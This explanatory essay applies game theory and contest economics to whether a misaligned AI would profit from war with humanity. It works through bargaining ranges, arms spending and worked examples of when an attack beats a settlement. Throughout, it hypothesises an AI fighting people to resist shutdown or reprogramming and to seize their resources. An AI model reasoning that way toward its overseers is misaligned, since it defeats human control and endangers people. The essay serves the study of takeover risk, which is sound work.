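# Would war between humans and a misaligned AI cost more than it gains?

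## What it means for a conflict to cost more than it gains

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those of the people it affects. It would use resources differently than they would, which gives the two sides a reason to fight. Conflict, or war, means an attempt by either side to take or keep resources by force. It doesn't require an army, and a human attempt to shut the AI down counts. Coexistence means any outcome in which both sides keep some resources without such an attempt, whether they trade, sign a treaty or leave each other alone. A war would use up energy, material and time that both sides could have used for other things, which seems to imply that neither side could gain from one.

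Wars waste a great deal, but some people have profited from them. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, used data on 60 countries over 150 years and found that output falls almost 10 percent, relative to the prewar trend, in a country that hosts a war of average intensity. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, examined Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet relations with Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society if they repress opposition and compel the population to cooperate. His evidence concerns the income from an occupation, which is only part of what a war gains or loses. Germany lost its conquests in both wars, and Japan lost its empire in 1945.

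The size of the waste therefore matters a good deal. In *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, the economist Monteiro (2025) called the cost of war crucial to quantify because models of war between rational parties depend on it. He added that most of what economists know about this cost comes from the Second World War or from Britain and the United States. There is no record of what a war between humans and an AI would cost.

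### Origin of the debate

Leong (2024) shared *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The paper argues that disempowering humanity would serve a wide range of misaligned goals, so a capable misaligned AI would attempt it. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that powerful human groups also have their own goals but mostly refrain from conquest because war is expensive. A violent takeover, he wrote, would involve "a lot of pointless destruction of resources". Dung answered that a single coordinated agent with enough power and no concern for anyone else would plausibly try to take control. The computer engineer Wei Dai granted that the simplest economic model predicts a settlement, but he pointed out that economists still disagree about why wars happen and thought war might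 be the default outside that model.

In July 2025 the philosopher Simon Goldstein published *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which was partly inspired by a comment thread between Barnett and Wei Dai and argues that the chance of such a war is significant. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which, under present law, humans and AIs each do best by attacking, although the fighting badly harms both. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" more broadly, for any failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, with or without force. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* sketches how AIs might bargain with one another. No published work appears to quantify every gain and loss in a war between humans and an AI. The existing figures are measurements from human wars, individual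 authors' published guesses, and hypothetical numbers that illustrate the arithmetic.

### Jointly costly and privately profitable

A conflict can cost more than it gains for both sides together, or for one side alone. If a thief breaks a $500 car window to take a $200 radio, the driver loses $700 and the thief gains $200, so together they lose $500. Such a conflict is jointly costly, meaning that it leaves the two sides together with less than they would have had under coexistence. A conflict is privately profitable if it leaves one side with more than it would have had under a stated alternative, whatever the other side loses. The theft is also privately profitable, because the thief ends up with more than if he had walked past the car. Showing that a war would waste resources therefore establishes that it is jointly costly, but leaves open whether it would be privately profitable.

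Economists have worked out what belongs in the joint loss from a theft. Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, write it as

C − C + L = L

where C is the value of the stolen goods, which the victim loses and the thief gains, and L is what the thief could have earned with the same time and tools. The goods drop out because they only change hands. Cowen and Tabarrok count any broken property as a further loss. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, gives the case of a thief who takes three radios from a house and drops one on the way out. He also counts what people spend to protect themselves, and he observes that stolen goods may be worth less to the thief than to the victim. With these additions the formula becomes

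joint loss = (V − T) + L + P + D

where V is the value of the goods to the victim, T their value to the thief, P the spending on protection and D the destroyed property.

Suppose the radio is worth 200 dollars to the driver, but the thief can sell it for only 60. The thief's effort is worth 20 dollars, and the driver afterwards spends 100 on an alarm and 500 on a new window. The joint loss is 140 + 20 + 100 + 500 = 760 dollars, but the thief still gains 40. He has a reason to break the window unless somebody can offer him more than 40 dollars to leave the car alone. The driver could afford to offer that much, because the theft would cost the driver 800 dollars.

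Wars between states can divide their costs just as unevenly. Federle and colleagues found no fall in output among countries that fought in a war outside their own territory, presumably because military spending made up for the disruption. This does not show that those countries came out ahead. The researchers caution that output is a poor guide to welfare in wartime, since a government can raise it by mobilising workers while its people live worse. Still, a war can cause a large loss where it is fought and only a small measured loss for a country that fights there.

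### Three baselines

Whether a war is a net gain depends on what it is compared with. The three natural baselines are the present division of resources, the best settlement the other side would accept, and a world in which the other side does not exist.

Goldstein gives an example in which each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys 20 percent of the resources in dispute. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total. If the total is 100 units, and the AI holds 25 of them today and the humans hold 75, each side expects 40 units from a war. The humans would accept a settlement that left them slightly more than 40, so the AI could obtain almost 60 by agreement. These numbers are illustrative.

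| Baseline | What the AI holds under it | War, worth 40 to the AI, compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Present division | 25 | gain of 15 |
| Best available settlement | almost 60 | loss of almost 20 |
| World without humans | 100 | loss of 60 |

The present division is harder to determine than the figure of 25 units implies, because an AI may not expect to keep what it has. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the owner has a strong reason to switch the AI off or reprogram it. That AI would compare what it expects from war with what it expects to hold if it stays peaceful, which could be nothing.

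Barnett was comparing war with a settlement when he wrote, under Leong's post, that a takeover is usually no better than trade and compromise. On that comparison, everything the war destroys counts against fighting, because the two sides could have divided it between them. But if nobody offers a settlement, or if neither side believes that it would last, the almost 60 units in the table are not available to the AI.

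A world without humans is not available either, since the AI could reach it only through a war and its costs. It is still a useful baseline because it shows whether the other side's presence is a burden or an asset. The table assumes that humans are a burden, but an AI that needs people to run its power stations would hold far less than 100 units without them, and perhaps nothing.

Any of these baselines can be measured as a share of total resources or as an absolute amount. In the same exchange, Barnett distinguished a future in which humans receive less than 1 percent of world income but live well from one in which they live in permanent poverty and oppression. If total resources grew a thousandfold, 1 percent of them would be ten times today's total. People who care about their share would consider a peace that left humans with that 1 percent a heavy loss, while people who care about how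 they live might prefer it to the present.

### The entries and their units

Six entries make up the comparison. Some of them matter only to the private result, because what one side loses the other gains.

| Entry | For the side that attacks | For both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| Resources seized | gain | no change, if they survive intact and are as useful to the new holder |
| Effort spent on fighting and defence | loss | loss |
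| Assets destroyed | loss of its own assets and of those it hoped to take | loss |
| Time lost | loss | loss |
| Joint production ended | loss of its part | loss |
| Risk of defeat | lowers the expected gain | no change, since one side's defeat is the other's victory |

Joint production is whatever the two sides make or exchange that neither would have alone. Salib and Goldstein imagine humans giving an AI computing power for its own projects in exchange for the cure for a deadly cancer. If one side destroys the other, it loses that exchange and every later one, so the size of the loss depends on how long the two would have kept trading.

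How much an attacker can seize depends on whether value lies in people's work or in property. *agi and war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the United States gains more from trading with Mexico than it could from occupying it, because most of the value of production today goes to people, who are hard to control. It adds that once AI can do the work cheaply, human labour will be worth little and people will live off their property, which is easy to steal. Liberman's cases weaken the claim about occupation, because the occupiers he studied did extract wealth from working populations. The claim about property holds only if the property survives its capture, since a burnt-out data centre is of no use to either side.

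Money is a poor unit for measuring the costs and gains of such a war. A price reflects what people will pay, and an AI may have no use for most of what people buy. A seaside hotel and an electrical substation might sell for the same sum, although only the substation would help an AI run. Goldstein suggests that AIs may care little about territory and that the two sides might fight over access to information or control of parts of the internet, which have no agreed price. War would also disrupt the markets that set prices.

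Physical units avoid much of this trouble. Both sides draw on the same energy and materials, and both can use compute, which is the chips and running time that AI systems need. Some of these units can be converted into one another using engineering facts. For example, a chip that draws one kilowatt runs for an hour on a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Lost time can be converted into lost size using a growth rate. If an AI's industry doubles every year, a war that sets it back by a year leaves it half as large as it would have been at every later date, for as long as the doubling continues. Both examples are illustrations, but neither rate depends on what anybody wants. Physical units leave out deaths, which for most people would be the worst part of a war, so human lives need to be counted separately.

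### What an AI would want, and what it would need

As Goldstein explains, an AI can pursue almost any goal better with more power, autonomy and resources, so it could want them without being greedy or hostile. This tendency is known as instrumental convergence. For example, an AI trying to prove as many theorems as it can and an AI trying to eliminate disease would both get further with more chips. The argument is strongest for open-ended goals, which an AI can always advance a little more. An AI whose only task is to translate one book has much less use for a second data centre.

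Whether training produces such goals is disputed. In the exchange under Leong's post, Barnett argued that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, selects models that earn reward but need not give them a tidy goal. Dung pointed to systems that single-mindedly pursue a score in ways their designers never intended. Even an AI that seeks more resources may prefer to buy them, as companies usually do.

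The AI's choice will depend heavily on what it needs from people. A dependent AI, like every AI system today, needs human labour for its power, chips and repairs, so a war that stopped people from working would cut off its supplies. A self-sufficient AI can run and expand its industry without humans but cannot leave Earth. It could survive the end of trade, and it would compete with people for land, minerals and energy. A space-faring AI is a self-sufficient AI that can also use the energy and matter of the solar system and beyond, so everything on Earth is a small part of what it could reach.

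Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He reasons that the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills. But an anthill also contains very little that a person would want. For a space-faring AI, both the cost of a war and the value of what it could take from humans might be tiny, and the result would depend on which is smaller.

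## When a settlement beats war for both sides

An AI that would gain from attacking might gain more by threatening to attack and accepting concessions in return for holding back. States face the same choice. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when they know beforehand that both will suffer losses. He argued that both would do better to agree on the likely result in advance and avoid those losses, so an explanation of war has to identify what stops them from agreeing. He therefore thought the common explanation, that a government goes to war when it expects to gain more than it loses, was incomplete. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AIs.

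### Fearon's model

Two sides, A and B, want the same thing and can divide it between them. Fearon represents it as a line from 0 to 1. If A holds a share x, B holds the rest, 1 − x. Here A is the AI and B is humanity.

If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting also costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B. A side's war payoff is what it expects to hold after a war, counting its chance of losing and its costs. For A this is

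p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

B wins with probability 1 − p, so its war payoff is 1 − p − c_B.

Neither side has a reason to accept less than its war payoff in a settlement, since it could fight instead. A therefore prefers a settlement to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as x being less than p + c_B. Both sides prefer peace whenever

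p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The divisions that meet this condition make up the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war costs anything, even if one side is almost certain to win.

Fearon illustrates the result with two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

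The model measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. One unit of damage is half the stake in a dispute over two units, but only a thousandth of it in a dispute over a thousand. Fearon notes that when two states have little to gain from defeating each other, their costs in the model are large even if neither expects much destruction. The same would be true of a space-faring AI if humans held very little that it wanted.

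### An AI that would probably win

Powell (2006), another political scientist, describes the cost of war as a shrinking pie, because fighting usually leaves less to divide. Suppose the stake is 1, the AI holds 0.5 of it today, the AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and the war would destroy 0.2 of the stake whoever won. The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named case.

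The winner would hold only 0.8, so the AI's war payoff is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the humans' is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The AI will accept any settlement that gives it more than 0.72, and humans will accept any that leaves them more than 0.08, so both sides will accept a settlement that gives the AI between 0.72 and 0.92. In Fearon's notation, the war costs the AI 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18 and costs humans 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02. The AI bears most of the cost because it is more likely to win, and the destruction reduces what the winner gets.

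| Outcome | AI | Humans | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present division | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| War, on average | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Settlement that favours humans most | just over 0.72 | almost 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Settlement halfway between the limits | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Settlement that favours the AI most | almost 0.92 | just over 0.08 | 1.00 |

The AI would gain 0.22 by going to war rather than keeping the present division, but the two sides together would lose 0.2. Any settlement between the two limits is better than war for both sides. At the halfway point, each side has 0.10 more than it could expect from fighting.

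The model doesn't determine which of these settlements they would reach. If the AI could make a single final offer, humans would do best to accept anything above 0.08. If humans could make that offer instead, they would keep almost 0.28. Both results are far below the 0.5 they hold today. A settlement halfway between the two would have them give up 0.32, nearly two thirds of what they have. A settlement can therefore be better than war for both sides and still be a disaster for one of them compared with the present.

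With the same numbers, the present division is safe without any negotiation if the AI's chance of winning, p, is between 0.375 and 0.625. War gives the AI more than its current 0.5 only if 0.8 × p is greater than 0.5, which requires p to be above 0.625. Humans also hold 0.5, so they would gain from attacking the AI, perhaps by shutting it down, only if p were below 0.375. Outside this range, one side could expect more from war than it now holds, so the other has to make concessions to keep the peace. The AI would be the one making concessions if it somehow held half of everything while it was still easy to switch off.

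### Three assumptions

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions, the first being that there is one true probability that a given side would win, and that both sides know this even if their estimates differ. Conflicting estimates can keep the two sides from seeing the bargaining range, and distrust can keep them from agreeing on a settlement within it. Goldstein expects both problems to be especially likely between humans and AIs.

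The second assumption is that neither side likes to gamble with the stake. Each likes a guaranteed half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon points out that a dislike of risk widens the bargaining range. Suppose that each side values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the stake is worth half as much to it as the whole. The AI would then accept about 0.65 of the stake to avoid a war, down from 0.72. Humans would accept 0.008, a tenth of their previous minimum. More settlements now beat war for both sides, but some of them leave humans with less than 1 percent of the stake.

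An AI might also enjoy risk. Fearon compares leaders who enjoy risk to compulsive gamblers, and he doubts there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. He reasons that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, but training might not give an AI the same caution. In the worked example, though, even a reckless AI could reach a settlement. It would end up with only 0.8 if it won a war, so it would have no reason to refuse 0.8 for certain, and humans would rather concede that much than fight. But if the AI's chance of winning were 0.5, humans would concede at most 0.6, and an AI that liked gambling enough would refuse.

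The third assumption is that the two sides can divide the stake as finely as they like. Fearon's example of a stake that is hard to divide is the Spanish throne, because a dispute over which prince should have it led to the Franco-Prussian War. He thinks such cases are rare in principle because the parties can add payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. Computing time and electricity are easy to divide. The right to switch an AI off is harder to divide, but a lottery could settle who gets it. Both sides would prefer a lottery to war if it gave the AI a chance between 0.72 and 0.92 of winning the whole stake and the loser honoured the result.

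Two further simplifications matter for humans and AIs. Fearon treats each side as a single decision-maker and sets aside wars in which leaders get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. But humanity has many governments and companies, and some of them might profit from a war that ruined the rest. The simple model also assumes that a settlement divides the full stake of 1, although two sides that feared each other would spend some of it on weapons.

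### Whether a stronger AI has more reason to attack

Barnett argues that an AI doesn't necessarily become more likely to attempt a takeover as takeovers become easier. A stronger AI would lose less in a takeover, but it could also obtain more through compromise, so the advantage of taking over might not grow. Even if the losses from a takeover were small, they could exceed what the AI would gain beyond a compromise.

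In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay about when AIs would try to gain power, he wrote that a violent takeover would also give everyone else a strong motive to fight back, including other AIs whose plans it would spoil.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects misaligned AIs to pursue a lawful alternative to takeover by campaigning for legal rights, taking jobs and exchanging their labour for property. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might become much cleverer than everyone else. He thinks such people would mostly work within existing institutions and would not overthrow the government.

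We can test the argument with the worked example. Suppose first that the two sides always settle at the halfway point, so the AI's share rises with its chance of winning, p. Its share is 0.8 × p + 0.1 and its war payoff is 0.8 × p, so war is worse for the AI by 0.1 at every value of p. Now suppose the AI's share stays at 0.5 however strong it becomes.

| AI's chance of winning | War payoff | Share if the division adjusts | War compared with that share | War compared with a fixed 0.50 |
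|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.10 | +0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.89 | −0.10 | +0.29 |

Barnett's argument holds if each side's share adjusts as power shifts. If the shares are fixed, an AI has more reason to attack as its power grows, as his opponents expect. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether humans would let an AI's share rise with its power.

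States have sometimes made such adjustments peacefully. Fearon mentions that France sold Louisiana to the United States, and that military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, but the two countries went to war that year. Fearon adds that seventeenth-century rulers could trade territory more easily than leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, partly because nationalism had made concessions harder to defend at home. A government that proposed to give an AI a third of the world's resources would probably meet similar opposition.

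The law is also an obstacle, since Barnett's route requires governments to let AIs own property. Even if they did, an AI's wage would depend on what someone will pay for its work, which may have little to do with its chance of winning a war. If anyone could copy an AI cheaply, competition between the copies might keep their wages close to the cost of running them. The AIs could then become very powerful as a group while earning little. Barnett's argument is more convincing for an AI whose work is hard to replace, because it might lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth without threatening anyone.

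The table also assumes that a war always destroys 0.2, although a stronger AI might win with less damage. If its chance of winning is 0.99 and the war would destroy only 0.02, its war payoff is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, and the halfway settlement gives it 0.9802. Barnett is right that a small loss from war is enough to make a settlement better, but here it is better by only 0.01. If negotiating the settlement and checking that humans kept to it used up more of the AI's resources than that, the AI would do better to fight.

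### The most that humans can bargain for

The model also sets an upper limit on what humans can keep under the threat of war. The AI will not accept less than its war payoff, so the humans' share cannot exceed

1 − (p − c_A) = (1 − p) + c_A

The most humans can demand in a settlement is their chance of winning plus the AI's expected loss from the war's destruction. In the first example, this is 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28. If the AI is certain to win, humans can demand no more than the AI would lose by defeating them. For the stronger AI, which wins with probability 0.99 and destroys 0.02 of what is at stake, the limit is 1 − 0.9702, or about 3 percent.

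People might need more to live than the AI would concede without a fight. Suppose that feeding and housing everyone takes 5 percent of the resources in dispute, but the AI would rather fight than leave humans more than 3 percent. If humans regard any share below 5 percent as worthless, no division satisfies both sides, even though both would lose something by fighting. Fearon's result fails here because his second assumption fails. Such people would prefer a 1 percent chance of victory to a guaranteed 3 percent of the resources, which would be worth nothing to them. In reality, 3 percent might keep some people alive, and those who expected to survive would then disagree with everyone else about whether to accept it.

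This is a serious objection to taking comfort from the model. If the objection is right, a settlement would be intolerable for humans even though it would be better for the AI than war. Economic growth partly answers this, since 3 percent of a much larger total could support everyone. But people have to eat while the economy grows, and an AI trying to expand quickly would have most use for the same resources in those early years.

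Humans could also raise the limit by making war more damaging to the AI. In the first example, if they could destroy a further 0.1 of the stake, the most they could keep would rise from 0.28 to 0.37. But their own war payoff would fall from 0.08 to 0.07, so they would have more to lose if the threat failed. The AI would have to believe that humans would destroy things they needed themselves. The damage would also have to reach something the AI valued, which would be difficult if its chips and power supplies were spread over many places.

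Barnett's points about other AIs and trade suggest two more reasons why the limit might be higher. First, if other AIs would resist an attack on humans, the attacker's cost of war, c_A, includes the damage they could do. They might have reason to resist if the courts and contracts that protect human property also protected their own. But they might instead agree to divide what humans own, and the attacker would then face little resistance. Second, the AI could be buying services from people or using property they own. A war would end that trade, so c_A also includes the trade's value to the AI, which raises the limit by the same amount. An AI that had no use for human work or goodwill would not have this loss.

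### Peace among animals

Another argument for expecting peace is that animals often have conflicting goals but seldom fight until one species is gone. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but they usually just swim somewhere else, and they almost entirely ignore plankton. On this argument, an AI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, and greater ability wouldn't change that, because it makes a rival easier to avoid as well as easier to destroy. The point about ability is sound, and resembles Barnett's. The cases also show that a large difference in power need not lead to extermination, but they are poor evidence of how likely peace would be between humans and an AI. Most pairs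 of species don't want the same things, so counting them makes peace look more common than it is among real competitors. The count also leaves out species that were wiped out in such contests. Being ignored can also be fatal, as it was for many rainforest animals whose habitat people cleared without any wish to harm them. And none of these animals negotiated, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether two sides that can negotiate would settle. In Fearon's terms, people leave jellyfish alone because they would gain very little compared with what they would lose by fighting. An AI that wanted the land and electricity that people use would have much more to gain.

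## How much each side would spend on fighting

Fearon's simple model takes the costs of war as given. Economists who study contests try to work out one of those costs, how much each side would choose to spend on fighting. They define a contest as a competition in which everyone uses up their own resources, whether they win or lose. Gordon Tullock developed the standard model to study lobbying for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, lawsuits, election campaigns and rivalries between siblings have the same structure.

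Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, review work that starts from each side's choice between using its resources to produce goods and using them to seize goods and defend what it has. Much of each side's effort in fighting only cancels the other's. For example, an AI might use compute to look for flaws in human computer systems while humans pay engineers to fix them. Neither effort produces anything that either side could use for another purpose.

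### The simplest contest

A contest success function is a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into their chances of winning. In the simplest one, a side's chance equals its share of the total effort. If the AI's effort is a and the humans' effort is h, the AI wins with probability

p = a / (a + h)

so 30 units of effort against 10 would win three times in four.

Suppose that the prize is worth V to each side, and that a unit of effort costs the AI k_A and costs humans k_H. The AI then expects to gain V × a / (a + h) − k_A × a. It does best to add effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

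V × h / (a + h)² = k_A

The same reasoning for humans gives

V × a / (a + h)² = k_H

If we multiply the first equation by a and the second by h, their left sides become identical. The two sides therefore spend the same amount:

k_A × a = k_H × h = V × p × (1 − p)

If the two sides are equally matched, p is one half, so each spends a quarter of the prize and together they waste half of it. If the AI's effort costs a tenth as much as the humans', the AI gets ten times as much effort for the same spending and wins with probability 10/11. The table shows the results for a prize of 100 units. Its numbers are illustrative, as are any others in this section that don't come from a measurement.

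| Cost of the AI's effort, compared with humans' | AI's chance of winning | Spending by each side | Spending together | AI's expected net gain | Humans' expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Half | 67% | 22 | 44 | 44 | 11 |
| A tenth | 91% | 8.3 | 17 | 83 | 0.8 |
| A hundredth | 99% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 98 | 0.01 |

The two sides waste the most on weapons when they are equally strong, and less as one pulls ahead. A side that is far behind gains little from spending on weapons, so it spends little, and its opponent can stay ahead without spending much either. The cost of weapons would therefore do little to deter an AI with a large advantage.

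An AI would get the same results if its effort were more effective but no cheaper. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) uses a formula that favours one side even when both make the same effort, perhaps because that side has better technology or favourable geography. If this advantage gave the AI a 10/11 chance of winning at equal effort, the figures would match the row for a tenth of the cost.

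If the two sides settled without arming, both would save this expense. The bargaining range is as wide as their combined spending, so there is less to gain from avoiding the contest as the AI's cost advantage grows. The range is about 17 units when the AI can arm at a tenth of the humans' cost, but only 2 units at a hundredth.

### People fighting for survival

The table assumes that the prize is worth the same to both sides, but people whose lives depended on the outcome might value it far more than the AI did. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines contests between players who differ in motivation as well as strength. In the simple model, the two differences can cancel out. If humans valued the prize ten times as highly as the AI did, they would have a 50% chance of winning even if each unit of effort cost them ten times as much.

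To do this, however, they would have to spend 250 units, which they might not have. Suppose they have only 50 and spend all of it. The AI's best reply is to spend about 17, which gives it a 78 percent chance of winning. Desperate resistance would thus reduce the AI's expected net gain from 83 units to 60 and raise the two sides' combined spending from 17 units to 67. A large advantage keeps total spending low only if the weaker side sees little point in resisting.

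### When small advantages decide the outcome

In some wars, a slightly larger force wins almost every time. Hirshleifer represents this with a number m, which he calls the mass effect parameter:

p = a^m / (a^m + h^m)

In the simplest contest, m = 1, and a side that makes twice its opponent's effort wins 67 percent of the time. If m is 3, it wins 89 percent of the time. A higher m makes small advantages count for more, so evenly matched sides have a stronger reason to outspend each other. Each spends m/4 of the prize, so at m = 2 their combined spending uses up the whole prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas mostly assume that m is no greater than 1.

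In the extreme case, which Hirshleifer compares to Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, the larger force is certain to win. Humans would never spend more than 100 units on a prize worth 100, and an AI that spends a tenth as much for the same effort could match them for 10. It can therefore count on a net gain of about 90. Neither side would settle on a predictable level of effort, since the other could then narrowly exceed it. If both randomise optimally, humans make no effort nine times out of ten, and the two sides together spend an average of 10 units. Equals would together spend an average of 100. Making small advantages decisive therefore raises total spending between equals and lowers it when the AI is far ahead.

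The winner might not take everything. *All-Pay Auctions as Models for Trade Wars and Military Annexation* (Kang and Unwin, 2020) models a contest in which the side that makes the larger effort always wins, but the loser forfeits only part of its resources, as when Russia seized Crimea. In the simple contest, spending is proportional to the prize, so a fight over a fifth of the resources would use up a fifth as much as a fight over all of them.

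Hirshleifer also criticized formulas that depend on the ratio of the two efforts because they rule out unarmed peace. If neither side made any effort, each would have an even chance of winning, and the first to make even a tiny effort would be certain to win. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the efforts, so that a side that makes none still has some chance. In one of his examples, two sides each value the prize at 100 and neither arms. In another, one side values it at 400 and spends about 66, while the other values it at 100 and submits, spending nothing but still keeping about 7 percent of the prize. Hirshleifer expected this formula to suit conflicts in which there are places to hide, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. A war with an AI might well be like this if the AI could hide copies of itself on many machines and people were scattered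 across the world.

### The paradox of power

A poorer side may also have reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting, because it gives up little by producing less and can gain a share of what its opponent produces. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that this incentive often lets poorer or smaller combatants improve their position relative to richer ones.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a model in which each side divides its resources between weapons and production, and the winner takes everything the two have produced. Suppose the AI starts with 60 units and humans with 140, and the two are equally good at both activities. Each then puts 50 units into weapons, which is 83 percent of what the AI has but only 36 percent of what humans have. They produce 100 units with the rest, and each has an even chance of winning them. The AI's expected share of the total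 rises from 30 to 50 percent, but the amount it can expect to have falls from 60 units to 50.

An even poorer AI could also gain in absolute terms. If it held 10 units and humans held 90, it would do best to spend all 10 on weapons, and humans would spend about 22. The AI would win about a third of the time and could expect to end up with nearly 22 units, more than twice what it had. Total resources would fall from 100 to 68, so the AI would gain from fighting even though the two sides together would lose.

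This example gives the AI's effort the same weight as human effort, unit for unit, but the weights are unlikely to be equal if the AI's operators can disconnect it. The paradox also has limits within the theory. Hirshleifer found that the richer side improves its relative position if the conflict is decisive enough, meaning that extra effort greatly affects the outcome. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the richer side has the better chance of winning if the sides dislike risk or if their contributions to production complement each other.

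Skill at peaceful work can be a disadvantage in this model, because a more productive side gives up more production when it spends time on weapons. If the AI had the same resources as humans and was four times as productive, but no better at making weapons, it would make half as many weapons as they did and win one time in three. Its overall ability matters less here than how good it is at fighting compared with producing. An AI that could easily break into computer systems but could not yet run a factory would have more reason to fight than one with the opposite skills.

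### The yearly cost of guarding a peace

Two sides that settle may still arm, both to deter an attack and to get better terms in the next negotiation. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show how much the two sides would spend if they split the benefit of avoiding war equally. If a war would destroy a fifth of the stake, two equal sides would together spend 40 percent of it on weapons they never use. If the AI's costs were a tenth of the humans', the two sides would spend 13 percent, and if they were a hundredth, 1.6 percent. If the stake is a yearly income, they would spend this much every year.

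Countries spend much less than that in practice. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that world military spending was over 2 trillion dollars in 2023, or about 2.3 percent of world output, with Japan at around 1 percent and Saudi Arabia at around 7. The model probably overstates the cost of an armed peace because it puts everything in dispute, whereas most countries don't contest all of each other's income. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also find that sides arm less when the division between them depends less on what each could get by fighting, and they suggest that norms against threats could have this effect. Another reason, from Dickson, is that a large prize draws relatively little effort if each additional unit is worth less to the winner than the one before.

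Even a modest yearly cost adds up. To compare it with the single cost of a war, economists discount future costs, which means counting them for less the later they fall. At a constant discount rate, a cost that recurs every year for ever is equivalent to a single cost of

yearly cost / discount rate

At a discount rate of 5 percent, guarding at the world's present level is equivalent to a single cost of 2.3 / 0.05 = 46 percent of one year's output. A war that cost less than that and made all later guarding unnecessary would be cheaper. This break-even cost rises to 115 percent at a rate of 2 percent and falls to 23 percent at 10 percent, so a patient AI would find permanent guarding more burdensome than an impatient one would. Skaperdas and Vaidya make the reverse calculation for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes put the cost to the United States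 at 4 to 6 trillion dollars, between a quarter and 40 percent of a year's output. At 5 percent, that is equivalent to paying 1.25 to 2 percent of output every year.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas work out when this reasoning leads to war. In their model, two equal sides dispute an income in each of two periods, and a war in the first eliminates the loser but reduces the income in both. Suppose the income is 100 units per period and a war would destroy 10 percent of it. Each side has an even chance of winning 180 units, so it expects 90 from war. If they settle, each receives 50 in both periods but spends 22.5 on weapons in the second, which leaves 77.5, so both sides do better by fighting. First-period weapons cost the same either way. If war destroyed 30 percent, each side would expect only 70 from war and 82.5 from peace, because it would spend 17.5 on weapons in the second period. War and peace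 are equally good when war destroys 20 percent of the income if the second period counts as much as the first, and about 14 percent if it counts half as much.

Some historical wars may have begun this way. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) argues that peace sometimes leaves both sides worse off than war would, and explains the Iraq War by the cost of continued arming. Arming can also create a feedback loop. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, a state that arms to deter an attack gets less out of peace because it has to pay for the weapons, and this makes its neighbour less secure.

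A decisive war should save the most on arms when the two sides are close in strength. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, find that countries of similar size arm most, so they save most by eliminating a rival. An armed peace is more stable between unequal countries, partly because it costs less. By this reasoning, the cost of staying armed gives an AI its strongest motive for war when it is about as strong as humans, and a weaker one once it is far ahead.

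An AI that went to war to save on guarding would also risk losing. Suppose the AI receives 80 units a year under a treaty and spends 2 of them on guarding. At a discount rate of 5 percent, its net income of 78 is worth 1,560 units today, and ending the need for guards would raise that to 1,600. If a war carried a 3 percent chance of losing everything, the AI could expect 0.97 × 1,600 = 1,552 units, which is less than it already has. The saving on guards would not justify a war even if fighting used no resources. But if humans held another 20 units a year, taking that income would be a much stronger motive, because it would be worth 400 units to a victorious AI, ten times as much as the saving.

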